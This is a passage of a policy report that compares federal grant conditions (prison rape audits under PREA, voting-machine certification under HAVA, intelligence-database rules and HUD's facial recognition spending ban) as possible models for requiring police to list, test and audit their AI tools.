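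A rule requiring police to list their AI tools is more likely to produce compliance on paper. A chief could copy the list from purchasing records and sign it in good faith. The list would omit face searches that her detectives ask another agency to run and any tool an officer tried for free. Federal agencies have also had trouble tracking such use. In 2021 GAO recommended that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the Drug Enforcement Administration track which outside facial recognition systems their employees use. Neither had fully done so by the end of 2025, but both planned to finish in fiscal 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026).

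A list of software is still easier to check than an incident report, because contracts and invoices exist whether or not the department reports them. An auditor could compare those records with the list and find any paid software missing from it. Borrowed and free tools would be harder to find.

Few states would openly refuse either rule, since filling in a form costs much less than rebuilding a registry. A rule requiring police to test their AI would be more like SORNA, because a state could compare the cost of testing with the penalty and decide to accept the penalty.

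Congress would also have to decide who collects the reports. James points out that if Congress makes police grants depend on reporting, the Justice Department's reading of the law could again keep the statistics bureau from collecting the reports. They would then go to the office that awards the grants, which James thinks might need more statistical expertise.

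## Prison rape standards: outside audits as a funding condition

The custody-death law relies on states to report on themselves, and many jails and police departments never report deaths that occur in their custody. The Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 (PREA) instead relies on outside auditors, who must inspect every prison once every three years. A state loses 5 percent of certain Justice Department grants if its governor doesn't certify that its prisons meet federal standards. PREA is the closest existing model for a grant that requires AI audits. Most states have taken part, but auditors have passed prisons where staff were abusing prisoners.

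### Ten years from the law to the first audit

Congress passed PREA unanimously. The act set up a commission to recommend standards and required the Attorney General to issue final ones, but barred him from imposing "substantial additional costs" on prisons, according to the statute's text in govinfo's *Crime Control and Law Enforcement*. In the act's findings, also published by govinfo, Congress cited experts' estimate that at least 13 percent of American inmates had been sexually assaulted in prison.

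The commission reported in 2009, the department issued its standards in June 2012, and audits began in August 2013. The standards apply to prisons, jails, juvenile facilities, police lockups and community confinement. They include rules on staff training, screening new arrivals for their risk of being abused, ways to report abuse, and medical care for victims. Auditors rate a facility on 43 standards, which contain several hundred requirements.

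### Certify or lose 5 percent

Each year a governor may certify that every facility under the state's "operational control" fully complies with the standards. This includes private prisons working for the state but not jails run by counties and cities. The governor must attach the year's audit reports and an audit schedule for the next three years, according to the National PREA Resource Center's *Governors' certification*. The governor must consider the audits but may also use other information. A governor who knows of problems in a prison that was not audited that year should not certify.

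Until Congress ended the option in December 2022, governors could instead give an assurance, which was a promise to spend the 5 percent on meeting the standards. For two more years, states could file an emergency assurance if they had audited at least 90 percent of their prisons. The last deadline was October 15, 2024, so a governor must now either certify compliance or lose the 5 percent.

The penalty applies to Byrne JAG and to a formula grant for juvenile justice. As with the registry penalty, the department takes nothing from the share that must go to local governments. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's example, a state with a $3 million JAG allocation has $2.05 million subject to the cut and loses $102,500.

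By the same method, Texas would lose about $365,000 if it stopped certifying its prisons. It certifies them even though it gives up twice that amount each year over its sex-offender registry.

### How an audit works

An agency must have each of its facilities audited at least once every three years, and a third of each type of facility every year. The Justice Department certifies the auditors, who need professional experience and must complete classes, exams, supervised practice audits and a criminal background check. Each agency finds, hires and pays its own auditor. The department and the Resource Center, a federally funded body that trains auditors, take no part in choosing the auditor or setting the price.

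The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *PREA Auditor Handbook* (2022) describes each step of the audit. Auditors should plan to spend 40 to 50 hours on the facility's questionnaire and documents before the visit. They must try to reach local victim advocates. Prisoners may write to the auditor as confidentially as they would to a lawyer.

The auditor must see every part of the facility in person. The auditor also tests whether things work, for instance by calling the outside support service that prisoners are supposed to be able to reach. The auditor, rather than the warden, chooses which records to read and whom to interview. The auditor must interview at least 10 prisoners in the smallest facilities and at least 50 in prisons that hold more than 2,500. Half are chosen at random, and the other half come from groups such as people with disabilities and people who have reported abuse. These interviews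 must be private and face to face.

For each standard, the auditor decides whether the facility exceeds it, meets it or fails it. A facility that fails one provision fails the whole standard. If the facility fails any standard, the auditor sends it an interim report within 45 days of the visit. The facility then has up to 180 days to fix the problems under a plan it writes with the auditor, who checks the fixes and issues a final report.

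The agency must publish the final report within 90 days, according to the National PREA Resource Center's *Audit Appeals Process*. An agency that successfully appeals a finding wins only the right to commission another audit. The public can also look up any audit begun since June 30, 2022 in the Center's *Directory of PREA Audits*.

The audit of La Palma Correctional Center, a prison owned by the company CoreCivic, followed this sequence (Arnold 2026, *PREA Facility Audit Report*). Arnold sent an interim report on December 29, 2025 and the final one on April 8, 2026, 100 days later. An auditor issues an interim report only when a facility falls short of at least one standard, so La Palma evidently had something to correct.

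### What the audits have achieved

In 2015 only 10 states certified full compliance, according to the Brennan Center's *Federal Funding Cuts Target Efforts to Reduce Sexual Abuse in Prisons* (2026). By fiscal 2023 there were 26, plus the District of Columbia. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *FY 2025 List of Certification and Emergency Assurance Submissions* gives the last results from before the assurance option closed:

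| Governor's choice, fiscal 2025 | States | Others | Effect on the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified full compliance | 25 | District of Columbia | None |
| Gave an emergency assurance | 21 | Guam | 5% reserved for meeting the standards |
| Did neither | 4 (Alaska, Arkansas, Indiana, Utah) | 4 territories | 5% lost |

The condition clearly produced audits, since the 21 states with assurances had to show that they had audited at least 90 percent of their prisons. It also drew in far more states than the registry law, even though the penalty is half as large. The assurance option probably helped, because a state that fell short could keep its money by spending some of it on its own prisons. Since fiscal 2026, those 21 states have had to certify or accept the penalty, which gives a governor more reason to certify prisons that are not ready.

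The department doesn't appear to publish the share of facilities that pass. It expects very few to comply fully without correcting something, and it tells auditors to write contracts that leave time for this work. A facility can fail dozens of provisions in the interim report and pass in the final one, so a final pass is weak evidence of how the facility was run before the auditor arrived.

It is harder to tell whether the audits reduced abuse. Prisoners made more than 36,000 allegations of sexual victimization in 2020, and officials substantiated 2,351, according to the Brennan Center. But allegations can rise because abuse is increasing or because prisoners trust the reporting system more, and many victims do not report abuse for fear of retaliation.

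Anonymous surveys get around some of this. In 2011–12, before the first audits, 4 percent of state and federal prisoners told the Bureau of Justice Statistics that they had been sexually victimized in the past year. In the Bureau's surveys of juvenile facilities, the share of young people reporting abuse fell from 9.5 percent in 2012 to 7.1 percent in 2018, after the audits had begun. The audits may have contributed, but the standards took effect everywhere at the same time, so there is no good comparison group.

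### A prison that passed

The women's prison in Dublin, California became the center of the largest sexual abuse scandal in the history of the federal Bureau of Prisons, and the official in charge of its PREA compliance was one of the abusers. The Senate subcommittee that investigated the missing custody deaths reported in December 2022 that the prison had passed a PREA audit while staff were abusing women there.

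The standards apply directly to federal prisons, so Dublin had no grant to lose. Its case is evidence about the audits but not about the 5 percent penalty. An auditor there relied on the accounts of women who had good reason to fear the staff, and on records kept by the same staff. Private interviews are meant to help, but guards can still see who goes into the room.

The auditor's random interviews can also miss victims. In a prison of 1,001 to 2,500 people, the auditor must interview at least 20 prisoners chosen at random. Suppose that 4 percent of the prisoners had been abused in the past year. Even if every victim were willing to talk, 20 random interviews would find none of them about 44 percent of the time. The auditor must also interview some prisoners who have reported abuse, but those interviews don't find victims who told nobody.

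The government later closed Dublin. Blakinger, Schwartzapfel and colleagues found more than 185 cases of alleged abuse in women's prisons around the country since 2021 (*A Federal Women’s Prison Became a “Rape Club”*, 2026). After the scandal, Congress created an independent office to oversee federal prisons but still had not funded it two years later.

State prisons have had scandals too. In August 2026 the Justice Department accused California of failing to protect women from abuse by guards, according to ABC News' *California prisons fail to stop guards from sexually abusing women* (2026). In Idaho, reporters uncovered widespread abuse by staff in women's prisons (InvestigateWest's *Idaho’s efforts to confront prison sexual abuse hampered by Trump cuts*). For fiscal 2025 both states had given assurances instead of certifying full compliance, so their governors had at least not claimed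 that their prisons met the standards.

### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

An auditor who finds many problems creates work and bad publicity for the agency that hired her. Federal rules bar her from taking money from that agency for three years before and after the audit, but they exempt payments for PREA audits, according to FindLaw's *Auditor qualifications* (2025). The agency can therefore hire her again in the next cycle, and a lenient report might improve her chances.

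Flat fees, which many contracts may use, can make this worse because an auditor who passes a prison immediately earns as much as one who spends another six months checking repairs. The Bureau of Justice Assistance warns that flat fees may reward auditors for finding full compliance, but it still allows such fees. It forbids bonuses that depend on the result. It also advises auditors to write into their contracts what happens if an agency dismisses them because it dislikes their findings.

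State employees may become certified to audit another state's prisons, and two agencies may audit each other if the audits are at least 12 months apart. Trading audits saves money, but it gives each agency a reason to go easy on the other.

Visits are also short. *WCF Final PREA Audit Report 2025* (Worm, 2026) records a two-day visit to Waiawa Correctional Facility in Hawaii, on October 20 and 21, 2025. Auditors gather more evidence from documents in the weeks before and after a visit, but most of those documents come from the prison.

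The department was unhappy with the first round of audits, according to *Auditing Audits* (Alves 2019), a student paper at the University of California, Los Angeles that relies on an interview for this account. The PREA Management Office, the part of the Bureau of Justice Assistance that oversees auditors, concluded that too many auditors had passed facilities without giving adequate evidence. It wanted to decertify the weakest, but the department's lawyers advised against it because those auditors could sue and argue that nobody had trained them properly.

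The office responded in 2017 and 2018 with supervised practice audits, a handbook, a signed agreement for each auditor and a more detailed report form. Alves compared audits of two Alabama prisons from before and after these changes and found no improvement. Her checks included whether auditors had interviewed enough prisoners and whether they had treated a written policy as proof that staff followed it. Two prisons are too few to judge a national reform, and the changes were very new. Still, Alabama was among the states that certified full compliance for fiscal 2025.

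In 2018 Congress also told the office to evaluate every auditor, publish the names of those it decertifies, and set up a system "for assigning certified auditors" to facilities. An obvious reading is that the government should pick the auditor, but the department adopted a weaker system, which the National PREA Resource Center's *PREA audit assignment system* describes. The prison agency still chooses and pays the auditor, but since June 2022 the auditor has had to send the office the contract, including the fee, and wait for approval before starting.

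The new system makes some conflicts of interest easier to spot. The office can see what an auditor earns. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their reports for 15 months, and the office can send two other auditors to review it. These checks cover only the audits the office selects, and they require staff time that it has since lost.

This record is not enough to separate the effect of agencies paying their auditors from the effects of weak training and short visits. To remove the conflict of interest, a government could collect a fixed fee from every agency, pay auditors from the common fund and choose them itself. It would then have to assign the auditors, and it would have its own conflict of interest if it wanted its program to look successful.

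### Cuts and new instructions, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Justice Department ended all funding for the Resource Center, as The Appeal reported in *Trump DOJ Defunds National Prison Rape Resource Center*. The center told its staff that the department was planning an "orderly shutdown" of the online system auditors used to file their work, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ rescinds funding from National Prison Rape Elimination Act (PREA) Resource Center*.

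Many of the center's dozens of employees reviewed audits, according to News From The States' *South Dakota loses federal funds*. South Dakota also lost the last $25,332 of its own grant. The Brennan Center estimates the canceled PREA money at $16 million. The department told NPR at the time that it was "focused on prosecuting criminals".

The department later restored part of the center's money, but only for training auditors and running the audits. It no longer pays the center to help prisons fix the problems auditors find. In January 2026 the Bureau of Justice Assistance was still telling auditors to work on paper and email their reports "until further notice". It listed two staff members in the PREA Management Office. In May it invited an application to run the center in support of the department's auditing duties (Bureau of Justice Assistance).

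The Brennan Center reports that there are only 253 certified auditors for more than 2,000 facilities, partly because the department had held few training classes even before the cuts. Each auditor would have to cover about eight facilities every three years, which would be manageable if they all worked steadily and lived near the prisons. Auditors who retire are hard to replace without new classes.

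In December 2025 the department also told auditors in a memo to stop applying the standards written to protect lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender prisoners (Just Detention International's *DOJ orders prison inspectors to stop considering LGBTQ safety standards*). That January, President Trump had ordered an end to case-by-case decisions on housing transgender prisoners. The Brennan Center cites federal data in which transgender people were ten times as likely to report sexual violence in custody.

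The memo came before any formal revision of the standards. A governor may therefore certify "full compliance" with rules that auditors no longer check. An administration that disliked an AI testing rule could likewise tell auditors to skip the error rates for different racial groups while the requirement formally remained in force.

### What an AI audit could copy

Several parts of the prison audit would work at least as well for software:

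| Prison audit | Police AI |
|---|---|
| The department certifies auditors and can decertify them | Would carry over, but auditors would need technical training |
| The auditor picks the records and the people to interview | The auditor picks past searches and test cases, so the vendor can't choose easy ones |
| The auditor tries the support line | The auditor runs the software on cases with known answers |
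| The facility has 180 days to correct problems | Would carry over, with a choice about whether police may use the tool meanwhile |
| The agency publishes the final report | Would carry over, though vendors may claim trade secrets |

For an auditor, software's clearest advantage over prisons is that it is easier to test. An auditor can interview only a few dozen prisoners in a visit, but can run thousands of face searches in an afternoon and repeat them exactly. A second auditor could check the first by rerunning the same test, which is impossible with a prisoner interview. A government office could also buy one good evaluation of a widely used product and share it with every department, though it would still have to check how each department sets up and uses the product.

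Other parts of a PREA audit depend on visiting a place. A prison has walls, a roster and a warden, so an auditor can confirm that she has seen all of it. But police software may run on a company's servers, and detectives may run searches using another agency's account. An auditor would need a contractual right to inspect the vendor's system as well as the department's. PREA offers a model for this, because a state that pays a county or company to hold its prisoners must write the standards into the contract.

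The interviews would also lose much of their value. An auditor knows where to find prisoners, who can describe how staff treat them, but no roster lists the people whom police questioned because of a false match. The auditor could interview detectives in private but would have to search case files to find those people.

A three-year audit cycle would suit software badly. Prison buildings change slowly, even if their staff turns over, but a vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight. An AI rule would need to require a new test after each major update and define "major". The standards would also have to be written faster. The commission and the department took nearly nine years to write PREA's, and an AI rule that took that long would describe products no longer on sale.

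The 5 percent penalty carries over least well, because PREA leaves county jails out of the certification so that a governor isn't punished for a sheriff's jail. If Congress copied that exclusion, a state would answer for its state police but not for the city departments that also buy AI with JAG money. To reach them, Congress would have to attach the audit to each city's own award. With 1,190 local awards in fiscal 2026, that would mean roughly 400 audits a year on a three-year cycle, many of them in departments whose whole grant is less than $81,000.

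## Voting machines: federal testing that states may adopt

The federal program for voting machines tests each product once, before anyone buys it, instead of auditing every agency that uses it. Congress created the program in the Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA) and made it voluntary for states. Most states have since written the federal tests into their own laws. By contrast, in 2026 a federal judge blocked the administration from using antiterrorism grants to force voting changes on states.

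### What Congress required and what it only offered

Congress passed the Help America Vote Act (HAVA) after old punch-card machines caused trouble in the 2000 presidential election. The act ordered states to replace punch-card and lever machines, and Congress gave election officials $3.65 billion in the years after it passed. The money did not have to go to voting machines, but officials spent much of it on them, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026).

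Some of HAVA's standards are mandatory. In federal elections, for example, voters must be able to check and change their choices before casting a ballot, and the voting system must produce a paper record that officials can recount by hand. Congress could impose these requirements because the Constitution gives it power over how states run federal elections. It has no similar power over local policing, so the voluntary part of HAVA is the better model for police AI.

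Congress set up the Election Assistance Commission, whose four seats are split evenly between the parties. The commission writes the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, accredits private laboratories to test machines against them, and certifies the machines that pass. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, chairs the committee that helps draft the guidelines. It also assesses the laboratories and recommends them to the commission. Version 2.0 of the guidelines breaks 15 broad principles down into more than 1,000 requirements, such as how a scanner treats a stray mark and what temperatures it must withstand.

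Federal law does not require states to use any part of the federal testing program. In *42 USC 15371*, the clause on state use of the accredited laboratories is headed "Optional use by States".

### How states made the tests binding

Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia require some part of the federal program, and 11 of those states and the District require full federal certification, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Election Assistance Commission Updates Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*. The rest of the 38 states require testing against the federal guidelines or testing by a federally accredited laboratory.

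Counts differ because some state laws are hard to classify. The commission's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025) counts 41 states, but its table supports only 37 or 38, depending on whether California is included. California writes its own standards, which must meet or exceed the federal ones. The table also lists Tennessee as having no federal requirement, although the text quotes a Tennessee law that requires federal certification for certain new scanners.

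The laws also differ in when they apply. Tennessee's applies when a county buys or leases a scanner. Ohio's requires a machine to meet the federal standards for as long as it is used, so a machine there can become illegal after a county has bought it.

The commission's *Categories of State, Territory, and District of Columbia Participation* (2011) listed 34 states that required some federal testing. Only Arkansas, Kansas, Michigan and West Virginia appear to have added such a requirement since. Over the same period, the number of states requiring full certification fell from 13 to 11, though some of that change may come from how the commission classified them.

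About twice as many states have these laws as meet the sex-offender registry standards, even though only the registry standards carry a grant penalty. Federal voting machine tests cost a state little because the manufacturer pays for them, and they save the state from paying for similar tests of its own. States were also used to such testing, because before HAVA the national association of state election directors had machines checked against federal standards. Alabama's law still cites those older standards.

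States that already tested voting machines saved money when the federal government took over the work. But most police departments pay for no tests of their AI, so a free federal test would not save them money. They would need some other reason to require it, such as a state law, a grant condition or fear of lawsuits.

Federal certification also matters in states that don't formally require it. An official in a state that tests machines to its own standards told the commission that, in practice, a manufacturer can't come to the state without it. VotingWorks, a nonprofit manufacturer, won certification in September 2026. Its director, Ben Adida, said it could now offer its machines in "just about every state", up from a very small number (Stella, 2026, *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*).

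### Verity Vanguard's route to the polling place

The first system to pass under version 2.0 was Verity Vanguard 1.0, a paper-ballot system made by Hart InterCivic, one of the three largest American manufacturers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The commission adopts version 2.0 |
| December 2022 | The first laboratory gains accreditation to test to it |
| February 2023 | A manufacturer submits the first application |
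| July 7, 2025 | The commission certifies Verity Vanguard 1.0 |
| April 2026 | Texas becomes the sixth state to approve it |
| November 2026 | Six Virginia localities are due to use it for the first time |

A manufacturer applies to the commission, then works out a test plan with a laboratory, and the commission must approve the plan before testing starts. SLI Compliance, the laboratory that tested Hart's Vanguard system, estimates that a system may have to meet about 1,200 requirements. Many apply to several components, so a new system can go through 6,000 to 8,000 separate tests. Testing Vanguard reportedly took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory staff time. SLI Compliance's *Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0 EAC Certification Test Report* (2025) lists outside laboratories accredited for tests of electrical surges, lightning and mechanical durability.

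If the laboratory finds a fault, the manufacturer must fix it before the laboratory can send in a passing report. If a requirement is ambiguous, the laboratory or the manufacturer can ask the commission for an official interpretation, which takes time but settles the question for later applicants. After reviewing the report, the commission keeps a copy of the approved software with a digital fingerprint, which officials can compare with the software on their own machines.

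Manufacturers typically pay a laboratory about $1 million to test a new system. That is around 12 times the average local Byrne JAG award, so no small police department could buy such a test itself. A manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers, but the fee also favors large companies. By May 2026, only two manufacturers had finished certification under version 2.0.

States then run their own checks. Texas charges $3,000 per component, has a panel of examiners inspect the system and question the manufacturer, and holds a public hearing. Several state officials told the commission that their state's process can add months or even a year.

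### What certified machines got wrong

Outside researchers have found serious flaws in certified machines. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist who has studied voting machines since 2004, writes in the CITP Blog's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified* that most systems bought before 2025 were easy to hack, and that an intruder could easily alter the databases holding the vote totals.

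Appel says the older guidelines were useful for checking whether a machine could count votes in normal operation and handle different states' ballots, but required very little security. A machine could therefore pass every test and still be easy to break into, even if the laboratory had done its work well. An AI evaluation could fail in the same way if it measured a face-matching system's accuracy on clear photographs and police then used it on blurry security video.

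Appel doubted that better guidelines would help until he served on the Texas panel that examined Hart's Vanguard system in 2025. He found a few security flaws that remained after federal testing, but judged the system much better designed than older ones. This is one examiner's view of one system, and Hart might have improved its security without better guidelines. Appel also warns that the commission could certify an insecure machine if a laboratory lacked the expertise to judge it.

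Manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their products, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the prison audits, but the voting program has stronger safeguards. The commission approves the test plan in advance and reviews every report. Adida describes the commission as closely involved from start to finish. But Clear Ballot, another manufacturer, notes on its website that there are only two accredited laboratories and that they can test only a limited number of systems at once.

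Federal testing also can't catch problems that arise after delivery. The commission's *Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 EAC Certificate Scope of Conformance* (2026) says that certification is not a finding that the system is ready for use in an election. *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (Shanton, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the later checks. Officials test each machine on delivery. Before or after an election, they run a known set of votes through it to see whether the totals match. Some also test randomly chosen machines on election day, in case someone has planted code that runs only while the polls are open. After the election, many compare a sample of paper ballots with the reported result.

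Police could test each new setup of a face-matching system on photos of known people, much as election officials test voting machines with known votes. The paper-ballot check would be harder to copy, because police have no equivalent of the ballot to show whether a match was right.

### Five years from guideline to ballot

The commission adopted version 2.0 on February 10, 2021 and certified the first system under it almost four and a half years later. It certified the first system under version 1.0 just over three years after adopting that version in 2005. Nobody submitted a system under version 1.1, which the commission adopted in 2015.

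The laboratories could not start testing until nearly two years after version 2.0 came out, and manufacturers had to redesign their products while supporting the old ones. According to *EAC Testing and Certification*, the commission set November 16, 2023 as the last day it would accept new systems under the older versions. It was another 20 months before any product passed version 2.0.

The commission's *Certified Voting Systems* lists four systems certified to version 2.0 by October 2026: two versions of Hart InterCivic's Vanguard, one system from Smartmatic and one from VotingWorks. Very few voters use them yet. The commission said that most equipment in use in 2026 was certified to version 1.0. Hart's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard®* names six Virginia localities, out of roughly 6,460 election jurisdictions nationwide.

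Jurisdictions replace their voting equipment after 9.7 years on average. Based on past patterns, the commission predicts that they will replace about 16 percent of their equipment by the 2028 election and just over half by 2032, though not always with version 2.0 systems. The new systems may cost 20 to 50 percent more than the old ones. Buying them for the whole country in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion, and federal money for voting equipment has come at irregular intervals. Some state laws cite the 2005 guidelines by name, which could prevent counties from buying newer, safer machines.

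### Re-testing after an update

A certificate covers one version of a system in one configuration. The manufacturer can use a shorter process for a small change, such as a security patch or a replacement part, but the change still needs approval. In June 2026 the Election Assistance Commission approved a new power cord for a ballot-marking device used in 17 versions of one company's system.

A larger change requires a new certification. Hart applied to certify its first Vanguard update on August 7, 2025, a month after the original passed, according to the commission's *Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026) page. The commission accepted the application in November and certified the update on June 26, 2026, more than ten months after Hart applied. Hart also needed certification for a new version of its older system to add a single device, according to the commission's *Hart Verity 2.8 EAC Certificate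 Scope of Conformance* (2026). The commission had already certified that device, but only as part of Vanguard.

If an AI vendor replaced its model every three months, it would release three more versions during a review as long as Vanguard 1.1's. Police would have to choose between an old version that had passed but might be less accurate and a current one that nobody had tested. Voting officials can tolerate this delay because they use their machines only a few times a year and keep them for about a decade.

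The shorter process for small changes would help only if someone could tell which changes to an AI system are small. A new power cord won't change how a machine counts votes, but retraining a face-matching model on new photographs could change its error rates for every group of people, even if the vendor called it routine maintenance. It would be better to run a standard set of accuracy tests on every update, which a laboratory could largely automate, and save the long review for new products. The laboratory would have to keep the test cases secret and replace them periodically, or vendors could tune their models to pass.

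Police would also need to know which version they were using. Election officials can check the digital fingerprint because they have the machine. If a police department's software runs on the vendor's servers, the department can't check it that way, so its contract would have to require the vendor to keep running the tested version and give notice before changing it.

### Taking a certificate away

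HAVA also lets the commission decertify a system. Under its program manual, the commission investigates, notifies the manufacturer and gives it a chance to fix the fault before making a decision. Former commissioner Ben Hovland and a co-author defend this process in the Center for American Progress' *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration*. The effect of decertification depends on state law. It could stop counties in Ohio from using a machine, but counties in a state that doesn't require federal certification could keep using it.

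Under *NOC 26-01* (2026), the commission removes a system from its active list once no jurisdiction uses it and the manufacturer no longer supports it. This step is administrative and does not imply any fault in the system.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rescind every certification based on earlier standards within 180 days. Only one system had passed version 2.0 by the deadline, September 21, 2025, so nearly every certified machine in the country would have lost its certification. State election officials and attorneys general objected in States United's *State EOs and AGs VVSG Public Comment* (2025) that the commission had no lawful way to do this. The commission states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that systems certified to version 1.0 keep their certification and remain safe to buy and use.

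The president then forced out the last three commissioners in July 2026 (ABC News, *Trump forces out Election Assistance Commission's final members ahead of the midterms*, 2026). The staff can still pay out grants and certify systems, as they did with VotingWorks' system two months later, but nobody can change the guidelines. Barbara Simons, who serves on the commission's board of advisors, told Stella that the guidelines are "frozen in time until we have commissioners". The commission had also lacked enough members to act from December 2011 to January 2015 and for most of a year starting in March 2018. An AI testing agency in the same position could keep certifying products against requirements written for models that vendors had already replaced.

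## Police databases and facial recognition: conditions on the tools themselves

Three federal grant conditions apply to particular police and security tools, though no federal agency certifies police software as the Election Assistance Commission certifies voting machines. The Justice Department limits whom police may enter in intelligence databases it helps fund. HUD, the federal housing department, bars housing authorities from using one of its safety grants to buy facial recognition. Police who buy facial recognition with Byrne JAG money must have a policy on its use. None of these conditions requires anyone to find out how often the software is wrong.

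### Rules for intelligence databases

Police keep intelligence files on people they suspect but may never charge, such as possible members of a gang or drug ring. An agency that runs a database of these files with money from the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, the law behind Byrne JAG, must follow a Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR Part 23. The current text dates from 1993, and it still had the same six sections in June 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies*.

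The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009) lets police enter a person in a database only on reasonable suspicion, which means enough facts for a trained officer to see a reasonable possibility that the person is involved in a definable crime. Police may not record someone's politics, religion or associations unless these relate directly to a crime they reasonably suspect. They may share an entry only with officers who need it for their work and whose agencies agree to similar handling rules, except to avoid imminent danger to life or property. The database operator must log who received the information, when and why. Someone must review each entry within five years and either delete it or record a reason for keeping it.

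Before it makes an award, the Justice Department must approve a plan for monitoring and auditing the system, and a senior official of the agency in charge must certify in writing that he or she takes full responsibility for it. The operator also needs the funding agency's approval before making a major change to the system's design. A similar approval rule for AI would let the Justice Department ask for a new test whenever a vendor replaced its model.

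Once the database is running, compliance depends heavily on the officers who add names. Each contributing department must keep a file that supports its entries and let the database operator inspect it. The National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center's *System Data Fields to Assist in Complying With 28 CFR Part 23* recommends that each record include an affirmation that the information meets the rule. An officer can tick that box whether or not the affirmation is true, just as a state official can report zero deaths in custody when there were some. Under the 2024 JAG terms, the Office of Justice Programs decides whether Part 23 applies to a system and may audit it "at its discretion". An agency that breaks the rule can face a fine of up to $10,000, which it may not pay with federal money.

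### What auditors found

In 2016 the California State Auditor examined CalGang, a gang database that police across the state shared. Its policies committed it to following Part 23. The auditor reviewed 100 people in the database and found that police lacked adequate support for including 13 of them. CalGang also listed 42 people who were supposedly less than a year old when police added them, 28 of them for admitting that they were gang members. More than 600 people had deletion dates beyond the five-year limit, many of them more than 100 years away.

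A simple program that compared two fields could have caught CalGang's entries for infants and its deletion dates set a century ahead. Officials from the agencies that used the gang database also oversaw it, so nobody outside was checking it. In 2017 California's legislature gave control of the database to the state justice department.

Fusion centers, where state and local police share intelligence with federal agencies, had similar problems. In 2012 the Senate subcommittee that later investigated custody deaths reviewed 13 months of reports drafted by DHS staff at these centers. DHS reviewers had canceled 188 of the 610 drafts before publication, some because they were useless and others because they might have broken privacy or civil liberties rules. But DHS could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centers, so it could not check what the money had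 bought.

### Data outside the rule

Police now search a lot of data that Part 23 does not cover. The Justice Department excluded criminal history records, fingerprint systems and old telephone records in 1993, according to NCIRC's *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993). A mugshot collection with face-search software resembles a fingerprint system more than an intelligence file, so it probably falls outside the rule too.

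Another problem is that the regulation's definition of criminal intelligence covers only information that someone has evaluated and linked to a person under reasonable suspicion. A police department could argue that Part 23 doesn't apply when software searches raw license-plate records or social media posts, because nobody has evaluated them. The Justice Department took a similar position on suspicious activity reports, the tips about possible terrorism that police share through a national network. It lets police share a tip that is "reasonably indicative" of criminal planning, which is easier to show than reasonable suspicion. Subjects of such tips sued, and in 2019 the appeals court for the western states ruled for the Justice Department.

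Whether Part 23 applies also depends on the source of the money. It covers systems supported under the 1968 crime-control act. Homeland security grants come from a different law, so a fusion center that relies entirely on them must follow Part 23 only if its grant terms or its own policies require it. The regulation directly binds few systems, the best known of which are six regional networks for sharing police information. Most agencies that follow it do so voluntarily and don't risk losing a grant by breaking it.

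### Cameras in public housing

HUD's Emergency Safety and Security Grants pay housing authorities for equipment such as cameras, locks and lighting. In May 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that some authorities had used such cameras to watch their tenants. The *Post* listed 13 cities that had used HUD grants to buy cameras capable of facial recognition, according to a summary in the trade publication Facilities Dive. Seven had no plans to use the feature. The other six planned to use it to spot people banned from the property, to help police or, in Cincinnati, to look for lease violations.

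Some authorities had also used video to find lease violations that justified evictions, according to Bateyko and Levy. Members of Congress demanded that HUD intervene, but the authorities had not broken any rules. The grant terms did not bar AI features or limit how an authority could use its cameras later.

By then HUD had already changed the terms for future grants. Bateyko and Levy describe its ban as a response to the backlash, but if they mean the reaction to the *Post* story, the ban came first. According to a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023), HUD's notice came out on April 21, 2023, and the story on May 16. Earlier criticism may have played a part, since members of Congress had proposed legislation on facial recognition in HUD-funded housing by 2019.

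The ban restricts what grant money can be spent on. HUD's *Capital Fund Emergency Safety and Security Grant (ESSG) Application* (2023), a set of slides for applicants, lists automated surveillance and facial recognition technology as newly ineligible expenses. HUD ran the next year's round under the same notice. The program still pays for ordinary surveillance cameras.

The ban covers only new spending from one small program, so housing authorities can still use facial recognition in several ways. They can keep the cameras they already have, since HUD has not required anyone to remove existing systems, according to The Habitat Group's *Bill Seeks to Ban Use of Biometrics in Public Housing*. They can also buy facial recognition with other money. HUD's *Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024), submitted to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, confirmed that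 HUD did not otherwise stop authorities from buying surveillance equipment with its grants, though it was considering similar limits elsewhere. An authority could also buy permitted cameras with the safety grant and pay for face-matching software from its own budget.

The program is also too small to reach most authorities. In September 2023 HUD awarded $10 million to 56 of them, an average of about $179,000. More than 2,700 authorities run public housing, so only about 2 percent received a grant subject to the ban that year.

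HUD would also struggle to detect a violation. It keeps no list of authorities that use facial recognition and does not receive their surveillance records. An invoice for face-matching software would be easy to spot, but a camera with the feature built in and switched off looks much like any other camera. If HUD finds a violation, it can give the authority 30 to 120 days to fix the problem and then impose sanctions.

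HUD only gave advice on the cameras already in place, so a housing authority that ignored it would not have broken a grant condition. In a letter to housing authorities, Monocchio (2023), the official in charge of public housing, cited "verified instances" of authorities using surveillance to over-monitor and punish residents. He asked them to use surveillance only to identify threats to residents' safety, and to end tenancies only over serious violence or repeated, serious lease violations.

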